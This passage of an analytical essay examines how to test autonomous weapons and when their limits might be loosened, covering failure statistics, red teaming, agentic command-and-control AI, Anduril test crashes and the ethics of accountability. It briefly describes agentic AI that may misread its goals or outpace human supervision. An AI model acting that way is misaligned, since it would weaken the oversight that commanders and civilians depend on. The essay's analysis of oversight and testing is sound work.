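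Each trial must give the weapon a chance to make the error in question. If testers send a drone against 299 tanks in an empty field, it has 299 chances to miss a target but almost none to attack a bus. To show that it makes few wrongful engagements, they need 299 encounters with buses, tractors, friendly vehicles and other things it should leave alone.

### Errors too rare to test for

Engineers ran into the limits of this method in civil aviation, where the most serious failures must be extremely rare. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

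Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli examined data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from a program one by one. Its chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aviation standard, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

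*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) concludes that, if assessors know nothing else about a system, a run of length *t* without failure gives only about an even chance of another run of that length without failure. More generally, if they start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of a further period *s* without failure is *t* / (*t* + *s*). After 1,000 launches without failure, there is a 91 per cent chance that the next 100 will also be free of failures, but only a 9 per cent chance for the next 10,000.

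Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. *CUBICS* (2026) still treats proof by mileage alone as impractical for rare catastrophes, and instead estimates the chance of failure separately for different driving situations.

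Trials can still be useful for weapons despite these results, because common failures take less testing to measure than rare ones. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles of driving could be enough to test for ordinary crashes, which are much more common than deaths. Similarly, an army can run enough trials to check whether a weapon stays within a limit of 1 per cent on wrongful engagements. But trials alone can't rule out a very rare fault that would turn hundreds of drones on friendly troops at once.

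### Gaining confidence through limited use

If nobody can prove a system safe in advance, one option is to deploy a few copies and add more as the record of safe use grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out how quickly the number of copies can increase in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2022). They ask whether the system is likely to get through a limited amount of future use without a mishap, which is much easier to show than a tiny failure rate over its whole lifetime.

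Assessors begin with a probability that the system has no dangerous fault. In case it does have one, they assume the worst-case failure rate consistent with what they know, which is low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden so far but high enough to cause a mishap soon. Each trial without a failure makes such a fault less likely, and so increases the amount of future use for which the chance of a mishap stays acceptably low. Bishop and colleagues call this amount the "confidence horizon".

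The table gives the prior confidence that assessors would need, according to Bishop and colleagues.

| Future use, compared with clean use so far | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-fifth as much | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times as much | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 89% | 95% | 99% |

For example, a navy might be 82 per cent confident that an automatic gun has no fault that could make it fire on friendly aircraft. After 100 clean engagements, it could be 95 per cent confident that the next 100 would also be clean. If they were, it could have the same confidence in the next 200. If the navy had started out 92 per cent confident, the first 100 clean engagements would have been enough for 95 per cent confidence in the next 500. As the last row shows, the method is limited when planned use is 100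 times past use, because nearly all the confidence then has to come from what assessors believed before the trials.

The horizon is measured in use rather than time, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. If assessors can justify five times as much future use as they have observed, two clean months with a fixed fleet cover the next ten months. When new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, a clean year covers only about the next year and a half. In another of the paper's examples, a fourfold increase in production after five years cuts the time to reach the horizon from 7.2 years to 4.5. An army that rapidly expands drone production in wartime would have the same problem, and would need to slow the expansion or accept more risk.

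Bishop and colleagues think the method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as automated trucks in a mine, and also the early use of driverless cars on public roads. The method depends on evidence from before the trials, such as careful development, code checks and laboratory tests. Nobody can credibly claim that a complex learned classifier has no faults, but assessors might have good reason to believe its error rate is below some very small figure. If that figure were 1 in 100,000, the method would work approximately for the first 1,000 engagements, because errors at that rate would add at most about 1 per cent to the risk.

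The method is therefore of little use for a weapon that is allowed to err in 1 per cent of engagements. A weapon with exactly that error rate will more likely than not have erred by its 69th engagement. Ordinary statistics suit such a weapon better, because its errors will be common enough to count.

Prior confidence can also be badly misplaced. Strigini (2025) gives the example of newly certified airliners. If 90 per cent of models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10 per cent have one in 100 flights, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the certifiers were wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where safety assessments were seriously wrong.

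A single mishap destroys the confidence gained by this method because it disproves the assumption that the system has no dangerous fault. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied how a related method could restore confidence after a mishap. The amount of further evidence needed depended heavily on whether assessors separated false alarms from missed dangers. In one example, a system had made about 900 billion correct classifications before its first failure. An analysis that separated the two errors required about 10 trillion more correct classifications to restore confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as an analysis that combined them. With weaker prior evidence, no number of further correct classifications was enough to restore confidence.

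This is a strong reason to record a weapon's wrongful engagements and missed targets separately. An army that logs only "mission failed" may conclude that it needs a modest number of further trials, when it would have learned from a more detailed log that it had misjudged how the weapon fails.

### What war does to the assumptions

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, test conditions represent future use, the system stays the same, and someone notices every error. Bishop and colleagues expect these conditions to hold for many machines in mines and factories, but each is much harder to meet in war.

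Drones launched together share software, weather and often targets, so they provide less evidence than the same number launched separately. Suppose an army runs 300 trials, 30 on each of ten days, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (29 × 0.1), or 3.9, leaving the equivalent of about 77 independent trials. If there were no errors, the army could conclude only that the error rate is below about 4 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent trials would support.

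Longer records don't necessarily solve this. Salako and Muhammad found that when assessors had some doubt about whether trials were independent, their worst-case confidence rose with the first failure-free trials and then fell towards zero as the run continued. A very long failure-free run might mean that the system is reliable, or that it has been operating in easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that a record with some failures could allow confidence to keep growing, probably because occasional failures make it less plausible that the system has only faced easy conditions.

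Tests can also leave out the conditions in which a weapon fails. System A, the imaginary weapon that errs in 10 per cent of missions in snow and never elsewhere, would pass any number of trials in summer. Even if 15 of its 299 trials took place in snow, it would have about a one in five chance of making no errors. To check a 1 per cent limit separately in ten kinds of conditions, testers would need 2,990 trials without an error. Testers may also adjust a weapon to the test site, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that repeated tuning in one setting can reduce a weapon's performance in others, including those that its training data covered.

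The enemy makes representative testing harder still, because *p* is fixed in the formula while the enemy is trying to raise it. Testers can't wait for the enemy to stop adapting, so they have to treat older results as weaker evidence and look for signs that performance has changed.

Retraining changes the weapon itself. If a manufacturer updates a drone's software every two weeks and the army can properly assess 100 engagements a week, no version will reach 299 trials before the next one replaces it. Bishop and colleagues suggest that assessors can carry over the old record if they convincingly show that the update did not make the system less safe. That is plausible for a change to a battery warning, but much less so for a retrained classifier, which may make new errors even if its average score improves.

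Finally, a record with no errors is good evidence only if observers would have noticed errors. If they detect half of all wrongful engagements, an army needs 598 engagements with no recorded errors to show that the rate of wrongful engagements is below 1 per cent. If they detect one in ten, it needs 2,995. There may be no one to inspect the site of an attack behind enemy lines, and commanders may have little incentive to look for mistakes that would take a useful weapon out of service.

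Missed targets can be even harder to count, because a drone that ignores a vehicle and flies on leaves no wreckage to examine. Salako and Muhammad describe the reverse difficulty in cars, when a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens. The safe outcome does not show whether braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Trials on an instrumented range avoid much of this uncertainty because testers know what every object is, but conditions there are less like those on a battlefield.

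### Simulation and adversarial testing

Live trials are expensive when each one destroys the weapon. At $50,000 per munition, 299 trials would cost about $15 million in munitions alone, and 2,995 about $150 million. Testers can save most of that by carrying the seeker on an aircraft, replaying recorded footage through the software, or simulating whole engagements.

Butler and Finelli showed that faster testing could help when a system receives inputs rarely. In their calculations, a system that received ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing to meet the aviation standard. One that received a single input a day, and that testers could check in a tenth of a second, would need about 1.3 years. An autonomous weapon may be closer to the first case even if it makes only a few attack decisions per mission, because its software may process many camera frames before each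 decision. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each test, which can take much longer than running it.

Simulation provides many trials cheaply, but the results apply to the battlefield only if the simulator includes whatever causes real errors. Strigini's reasoning about airliners applies here. Suppose 3 million simulated engagements without an error show an error rate below one in a million, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something that raises the real rate to 1 per cent. The average risk of an error is then about one in 2,000, almost entirely because the simulator may be wrong. Another 3 million simulations would hardly change that figure, but 300 live trials could, by revealing whether the simulator is wrong.

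Adversarial testers, often called a red team, try to make the system fail. In an afternoon, they can find a decoy that years of ordinary trials would not include, and one confirmed failure proves that a weakness exists. But they deliberately choose difficult conditions, so their success rate does not measure how often the system would fail in normal use. Failure to find a weakness is also hard to interpret, since the enemy may be more inventive than the red team.

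Testers can convert results from difficult scenes into an overall error rate if they know how often those scenes occur. If a classifier errs in 20 per cent of trials with low sun and wet glass, and such scenes make up one engagement in 100, they add 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. This method works for weather, which meteorologists can measure, but works poorly for decoys, because the enemy will use them more often after learning that they fool the classifier.

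Simulation and adversarial testing are most useful for finding faults and deciding where to focus live trials. They can also strengthen the prior evidence that Bishop and colleagues' method needs. Neither can replace a record from realistic use for estimating how often a weapon will err.

### Agentic systems in command and control

Agentic systems, which can plan their own steps, use other programs and remember what they have done, are even harder to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agentic systems weaken.

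| Assumption | What testers usually rely on | How an agentic system weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and test samples of each | It can take many different sequences of steps, some of them unsafe |
| Specifiable inputs | They know what information it will receive | It chooses sources to search while running |
| Fixed connections | Its tools and links to other systems are known beforehand | It may gain tools or other agents after approval |
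| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can change every later step |
| Current evidence | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory can alter its behaviour without a software update |
| Stable objective | Its goal stays the same | It may reorder or misread its goals |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents may interact in ways that separate tests miss |
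| Supervisability | An operator understands it and has time to intervene | It adapts and delegates work faster than an operator can follow |

One of their scenarios shows why the first assumption matters. A planning system proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes reassigning the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could reasonably put both proposals in the class "reassign a unit" and examine only one. If the tester examined the maintenance proposal, the test would miss a potentially disastrous order.

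Richard and colleagues conclude that existing evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. They think testers can still support narrower claims if the methods mature. Testers might show that a system works within a tightly defined mission, judge its whole sequence of steps and not just the result, build in rules that block forbidden actions as it runs, and measure how much its behaviour varies between runs. Some of this evidence would have to come from monitoring the system in service.

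They did not assess whether supervisability can be recovered, because that would require experiments with human operators. This gap is important because governments often cite human oversight as the main safeguard, and experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues showed that busy people can be poor at monitoring steady automation.

The study excludes rule-based systems and simpler kinds of machine learning, so it leaves open whether armies can test a Harpy or a small image classifier. It applies to them indirectly, when agentic software assigns their search areas or recommends their targets. A drone with an excellent test record can still attack the wrong place if another program sends it there.

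### The Anduril trials

Public test evidence on current weapons is sparse, and most of it comes from press reports of failures. In November 2025, Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of the company's Altius drones had crashed in tests that month, one after a nosedive of 8,000 feet. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* says the nosedive happened over Eglin, a U.S. Air Force base in Florida, and that the other drone spiralled to the ground. One of Anduril's Ghost X unmanned helicopters had also crashed during army training in Germany in January 2025. According to DroneXL (2025), Anduril blamed a rotor malfunction and said it had fixed the fault, while an army officer said the aircraft still needed better power management in extreme cold.

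A day before the Reuters report, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) had described problems with Anduril's software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises the Journal as reporting that more than a dozen drone boats running the firm's Lattice software stopped automatically during a test in May because they had not followed their instructions. It also relays Reuters' finding that Ukrainian troops were frustrated with the Ghost reconnaissance drone, which struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

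Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, called the incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said failures are a natural and intentional part of testing. Prior added that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments.

The company is right that a crash on a test range is not in itself evidence of a bad weapon. Engineers who never see a failure may be testing too gently, and it is much better to find a fault over a test range in Florida than over a town. The boats' automatic stop may have been a safety feature working as intended, since stopping is usually safer than carrying on when a boat isn't following instructions.

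How a company chooses its tests and demonstrations limits what it can claim from its successes. If engineers choose tests to push a drone to its limits, neither the crashes nor the clean flights give its error rate in ordinary use. Demonstrations are likely to understate that rate, because firms usually arrange them to go well. A company can't put a combined total of tests, demonstrations and deployments into the zero-failure formula without breaking down the conditions, software versions and failures in each.

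None of these reports gives a rate of wrongful engagements. They cover flight, power, navigation and response to commands, all of which affect whether a drone reaches its target. The Altius could fly 2,000 hours without crashing and still be poor at telling a military lorry from a civilian one. To judge that, a buyer would need results from trials in which the drone encountered both kinds of lorry.

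### Who checks the evidence

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of major weapons in realistic conditions and reports to Congress. In May 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the director's office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, saying that a review had found redundant work there.

The cut leaves fewer people outside the armed services to ask whether a trial included jamming, civilian traffic or winter weather, and whether results from an old software version still apply. Answering these questions takes more expert judgement than counting successes, and a service eager to field a weapon has less reason to ask them. The cut does not directly reduce the number of trials, since the services have their own test agencies.

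Some delay in testing may still be unnecessary. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) treats testing and oversight as barriers to adopting AI, but argues that the Pentagon should modernise them rather than eliminate them. Steckler, who has served as an Army aviation officer, warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use the systems. The paper recommends spending more on red teams and test environments, which could produce useful evidence faster without lowering the standard of proof.

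## The argument for loosening limits as reliability is shown

Armed forces can loosen their limits on an autonomous weapon by accepting a higher error rate, requiring less proof that the weapon meets the existing limit, or removing some human checks on its use. People who argue that a weapon has "earned" more freedom often don't specify which they mean. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), several practitioners expected human oversight to become less direct as AI improves, and one spoke of gaining enough confidence to "incrementally release the human". That proposal would reduce human checks, but it doesn't imply accepting a higher error rate.

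Testers ask for proof because they don't know how a weapon will perform, and operators check its choices because some may be wrong. Evidence that errors are rare weakens both reasons, but it doesn't justify allowing more errors. If a navy allows 10 wrongful engagements per 1,000 and its automatic gun makes 2, the gun is better than it has to be, but the navy has no new reason to accept 20.

### Less proof for the same error rate

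Military buyers have long asked for less proof from suppliers with good records. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) set rules for inspecting batches of goods by testing a sample from each. After ten accepted batches in a row, inspectors could switch to "reduced" inspection, with smaller samples, if they had found few enough defects and production was steady. A single rejected batch returned them to normal inspection, and two rejections within five batches made inspection stricter than normal. The defect rate the buyer considered satisfactory stayed the same throughout. The Pentagon has since cancelled the standard, but *MIL-STD-1916*, which buyers can use instead, keeps the same stages.

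Smaller samples are worse at finding bad batches. If 2 per cent of the items in a batch are faulty, a sample of 100 has a 13 per cent chance of containing no faulty items, and a sample of 40 has a 45 per cent chance. Inspectors can accept the weaker test because a bad batch is less likely after ten good ones. The 1989 standard ruled out this kind of sampling where defects had to be as rare as a few per million, so it is not a model for checking weapons for very rare, catastrophic faults.

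### When more error might be acceptable

An armed force needs a further reason to accept more errors, such as greater military benefit or lives saved. Suppose the navy could set its gun to fire sooner, which would raise wrongful engagements from 2 to 6 per 1,000 but stop ten more missiles. The navy's reason for accepting the four extra errors would be the ten missiles stopped, though the record helps it estimate both numbers.

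Limits that include a safety margin are a partial exception. A navy that could tolerate 10 errors might set a limit of 5 in case its tests had missed something. If later evidence removed that doubt, the navy could reasonably raise the limit to 10. It would be giving up the margin without changing its view of how much harm is tolerable.

A good record can even be a reason to tighten the limit. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) call the reliability that a system must achieve its "tolerance level". They argue that autonomous weapons must put non-combatants at less risk than all-human forces would, and must keep that risk as low as technologically feasible. Once a gun's record shows that 2 errors per 1,000 engagements is feasible, a limit of 10 looks too generous. The new limit would still need to allow for chance, since a gun that averages 2 errors per 1,000 will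 make 4 or more in about one in seven runs of 1,000.

Israel's use of Lavender, a program that scored people in Gaza by their resemblance to known militants, shows how easily an army can fail to ask how much error is acceptable. Lavender helped select targets but did not fire weapons. According to an article by the Israeli magazine +972, reposted by iSideWith, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections about two weeks into the war and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists automatically. Fortune (2024) reported that the lists at one point held as many as 37,000 people and that officers spent only seconds on each. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the Israeli military replied that analysts must examine every target independently.

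If +972's account is right, the sample was large enough to measure the error rate fairly well, but it could not establish that one mistake in ten was acceptable. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 with no such link.

### The argument in steps

The general case for loosening limits has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Limits exist to contain the harm that people expect from a weapon's errors.
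2. Strict limits have costs of their own.
3. A record can show that the harm will stay low.
4. The record applies to the weapon's next use.
5. Those responsible may therefore loosen the limits.

Ordinary engineering supports the idea that limits exist to contain expected harm. Simpson and Müller point out that nobody builds every bridge to survive a flood expected once in 300 years, because the money would do more good elsewhere. Engineers balance the cost of building against the value of the bridge and the harm its failure would cause.

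Simpson and Müller also consider who would suffer that harm, which a total can conceal. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but makes one million people five times as likely to die as before. Many people would reject the second policy even though it saves more lives. By the same reasoning, using a weapon that reduced civilian deaths across a whole war could still wrong the inhabitants of one town if it put them in greater danger than soldiers would have. To support looser limits, a record would therefore have to cover the risk to each group of civilians as well as the overall average.

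### The cost of waiting

CSIS argues in its paper on autonomy that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture." Russia is learning from every engagement in Ukraine, and the United States cannot match that by deliberating. Keeping people in control is also labor-intensive. CSIS estimates that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander.

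The Pentagon went further in January 2026, when Pete Hegseth wrote in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He meant the risks from AI that does not quite do what people intend. He called for eliminating "blockers", including testing and certification where they inhibit rapid fielding, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He told officials to approach risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

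There is a serious moral argument against delay. If a new interceptor would save ten soldiers a month, then during a further year of trials 120 soldiers would die who could have been saved. The trials would be worth it only if they were likely to prevent more harm than that, and people who ask for more or less testing should be willing to make the comparison. The memorandum asserts that delay is the greater risk without estimating the harm from either delay or insufficient testing. It also covers military AI in general, from office software to battle management, although a delay that is intolerable for a missile interceptor may be acceptable for a drone that hunts vehicles near a town.

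Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the speed of adoption and ignores reliability and performance. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact". But the memorandum doesn't require a count of wrongful engagements, and a programme that reports its speed every month but never reports its errors will probably improve its speed rather than reduce its errors.

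Moving faster doesn't always bring a military benefit either. Steckler finds that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran without producing strategic success. Steckler still shares the worry about delay, because an army that waits for a major war may not have time to build factories, find alternatives to Chinese components and rewrite its doctrine. Those are good reasons to start early, but an army can do all three without raising the error limit.

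Much of the case for speed concerns learning, and armies can learn in exercises as well as in combat. CSIS recommends exercises in places the United States controls and systematic evaluation of how the systems behave and where they fail. In an exercise, testers can stop the trial, and a mistaken identification need not kill anyone. Combat involves real jamming and an adapting enemy, but mistakes can kill people and may go unnoticed. Russia may therefore learn a great deal about jamming from each engagement but much less about wrongful attacks.

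The argument from learning therefore supports broad freedom to experiment, including with weapons that are not yet good enough to use. It gives much weaker support for relaxing limits in combat, where armies would need to show that they could not learn the same thing from exercises.

### A record earned with a human check

Suppose an army accepts up to 10 wrongful engagements per 1,000. Operators check each target a weapon selects, and 2 of the first 1,000 engagements are wrongful. If the check catches half of the weapon's errors, the army should expect 4 per 1,000 without it, which is well within the limit. Removing the check would also speed up attacks and stop operators from mistakenly rejecting valid targets.

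The calculation depends on the share of errors that operators catch. That share cannot be inferred from the 2 wrongful engagements, because very different weapons could have produced the same record.

| Share of errors that operators catch | Wrongful engagements per 1,000 with the check | Expected without it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 2 | 8 |
| 80% | 2 | 10 |
| 90% | 2 | 20 |

A poor weapon can build up an excellent record if its operators are very good at catching its errors, and removing the human check would do the most damage in that case. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) emphasises that human checkers lose vigilance when automation is reliably right, so the share of errors they catch can also change.

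The army can make much better use of its engagement records if they include the errors that operators stop. If 2 errors get past operators in 1,000 independent engagements, the army can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate with the check is below about 6.3 per 1,000. Doubling that to allow for removing the check gives 12.6, which is over the limit. If the army has also logged 2 errors that operators caught, it can count all 4, and the upper bound on the weapon's own error rate is about 9.2 per 1,000. The same 1,000 engagements would then be just enough to support removing the check.

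Waymo, which makes driverless cars, has dealt with the same problem. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) reported 17 collisions or minor contacts in 6.1 million miles of automated driving in Arizona with a trained operator at the wheel. They also simulated what the software would have done if operators had not taken over, and found another 29 contacts that would probably have happened. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed nearly two-thirds of the total, and five of the eight most serious events in the full study, which also covered 65,000 miles without an operator.

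Schwall and colleagues describe such simulations as informative but not definitive, because they depend on guesses about how other drivers would have reacted. An army's task is easier in one respect, because the weapon's software has already selected a target by the time an operator rejects it, so nobody needs to simulate the choice. But someone still has to find out whether the rejected target was military, and an army at war may have little interest in targets it did not attack.

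The army would also use up the margin if it kept the check but used the weapon five times as often. It should then expect 10 wrongful engagements, as many as it was willing to accept in the first 1,000, although the rate is still 2 per 1,000. If the army also removes the check, the expected number rises to 20. Simpson and Müller compare the risks that whole forces impose on non-combatants, and by that measure heavier use counts just as much as a higher error rate.

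### Applying the record to the next use

A record of reliability is most convincing when little has changed. A ship's gun that has engaged similar missiles over open sea for years, with the same software, will probably perform much as before on its next patrol. The Department of Defense's inspection rules relied on this kind of stability. As far as practicable, each batch had to contain one type of product made under essentially the same conditions, and inspectors could no longer use smaller samples if production became irregular.

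Weapons in a changing war often fail that requirement. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that reliability depends on where a weapon is used. A record of reliability on the open sea therefore supports fewer checks there but gives little reason to remove checks in a port. Hegseth's strategy adds another difficulty by requiring AI suppliers to make their latest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A new model may well be better than the one it replaces, but it has no record in service. If a weapon used such models, an army that updated it every month would have to keep checks that it could have dropped for an older, less capable version.

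In the wider dispute about a ban, *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* requires opponents of a ban to show that the weapons can comply with the laws of war, and supporters to establish any other reasons for prohibition. The same division makes sense here. People who want to remove a check should have to show that a record carries over, because they usually have the test data and civilians near the target do not.

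If all four premises hold for a particular weapon and place, an armed force may relax its requirements for proof and human checks, for example by testing less often or no longer confirming each target, as long as the expected harm stays within the limit. Raising that limit would require a further argument that the extra errors are worth accepting.

### Objections that no error rate can answer

Some opponents think limits do more than contain harm. Ramos, the former Ranger, believes that killing at close range requires human judgement. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that autonomous weapons could erode accountability for unlawful killings. On these views, a lower error rate does not address the main problem.

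The Red Cross takes a similar position on weapons that target people. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The Red Cross urged them to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, a good record might justify fewer checks on a weapon that attacks radars, but one that targets soldiers would be prohibited however reliable it was. Some national laws already have a comparable effect. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* covers a defence case in which the law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, however well the technology performs.

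Not everyone who opposes these weapons today holds this view. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence but argued that current frontier AI is not reliable enough to power them. He also doubted that they could exercise the judgement of trained troops without proper oversight. Better evidence could answer most of his objection, but not Ramos's.

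The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the accountability argument in 2007. He argued that if an autonomous weapon kills people who are trying to surrender, its designers are not responsible, because they built it to act in ways they could not predict. Its commander could not predict its actions either and so is not responsible, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies may not use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for killing in war.

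Simpson and Müller reply that people who hand a dangerous task to something unfit for it are responsible for the result. They draw a comparison with the leaders of an army of child soldiers, who cannot escape blame by pointing out that the children made their own choices. This answer is convincing when an army uses a weapon carelessly, but less so when the army has done everything right. Simpson and Müller accept that, if it is morally permissible to use a weapon that attacks one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, nobody may be to blame for those deaths, although someone may owe compensation. A bereaved family might reasonably find that answer inadequate. If a careful soldier had made the same mistake, the family might be no better off, but they could at least ask the soldier why it happened.

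Sparrow later examined a different objection in *Robots and respect* (2016), that killing by machine fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. Sparrow concedes that the strongest form of this argument treats the robot itself as the killer. If the weapon is only a tool people use to kill, what counts as disrespect depends largely on convention. Simpson and Müller expect that convention to fade as robots become familiar, much as people got used to artillery. Sparrow thinks the convention is still enough to justify demanding a ban.

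The main reply to all these objections is that preventable deaths count morally too. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that states would be obliged to use autonomous weapons if they followed the laws of war as well as remotely piloted drones do, partly because fewer soldiers would have to carry the psychological and moral burden of killing. The case is stronger if the weapons also spare civilians, as Ronald Arkin hopes. Suppose soldiers would kill 40 civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill 20. Anyone who insists on using soldiers has to justify 20 additional deaths by arguing that how people are killed matters more than whether those 20 survive.

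That reply has force only if soldiers are the real alternative and the figure of 20 comes from evidence that applies to the operation. It is also weaker where a person could supervise the weapon with few drawbacks, because an army could then save most of the same lives and keep someone answerable for each attack.

In some places, removing the check may take away very little human judgement. Wood's example is an autonomous weapon that clears an enemy trench and is limited to that trench and a short period. Armies already shell trenches without deciding about each soldier inside, so a commander who sends the weapon makes much the same judgement as one who orders a barrage. Someone who thinks every killing needs its own human decision would have to object to the shelling as well.

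## The risks of loosening limits too early

Even people who don't object in principle to a machine clearing a trench have reason to be careful about removing checks because it has a good record. Some kinds of failure barely show up in a record until they happen, and some do more harm once the checks are gone.

### When every copy fails at once

Suppose 1,000 soldiers take part in an operation, and each has a 1 per cent chance of making a wrongful engagement, independently of the others. They will make ten errors on average, and the chance of 20 or more is only about one in 300. Now suppose 1,000 identical machines do the same job and have a 1 per cent chance of all failing together. They also average ten errors per operation, but about one operation in 100 produces 1,000 errors and the rest produce none.

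This kind of shared failure makes the machines' record misleading. After 50 operations, the soldiers will have made about 500 errors, while there is a 60 per cent chance that the machines will have made none. An army that compared the two records would probably loosen its limits on the machines, even though the expected number of errors in the next operation is the same for both.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that human variety protects armies against mass failure, because different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions. A software flaw in one weapon, by contrast, probably exists in every copy. Scharre gives the example of eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific, which lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the International Date Line because of a fault that testers had missed. People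 can also fail together, as when a false intelligence report leads a whole brigade to make the same mistake.

The harm from a shared failure also depends on how much a weapon can do before someone stops it. Scharre compares anti-radar weapons that could all use the same faulty seeker. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew chose, so it has little time to find a wrong target. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours but can attack only once. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all. A shared failure could cause at most 50 wrongful engagements with 50 Harpies in the air, but 200 with 50 drones carrying four missiles each, even if both fleets met the same limit on the error rate per engagement.

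An army can reduce the danger by using several designs. The table assumes that each design has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely in an operation, independently of the others.

| Fleet of 1,000 machines | Average errors | Chance that at least one design fails | Errors if one design fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One design | 10 | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two designs, 500 of each | 10 | 2% | 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
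| Ten designs, 100 of each | 10 | 9.6% | 100 | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Splitting the fleet among several designs makes a failure more likely but much smaller. The benefit depends on the designs having different faults. The shared failures of eight models in the HumanSightBench vision test suggest that this is hard to ensure with learned classifiers.

Limiting the number of drones launched at once limits the scale of a failure, whatever its cause. An army that launches 50 and checks the results before launching more can lose control of only 50 at a time. But someone has to be able to see the results, and the army gives up the advantage of attacking in mass.

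### Accidents in tightly linked systems

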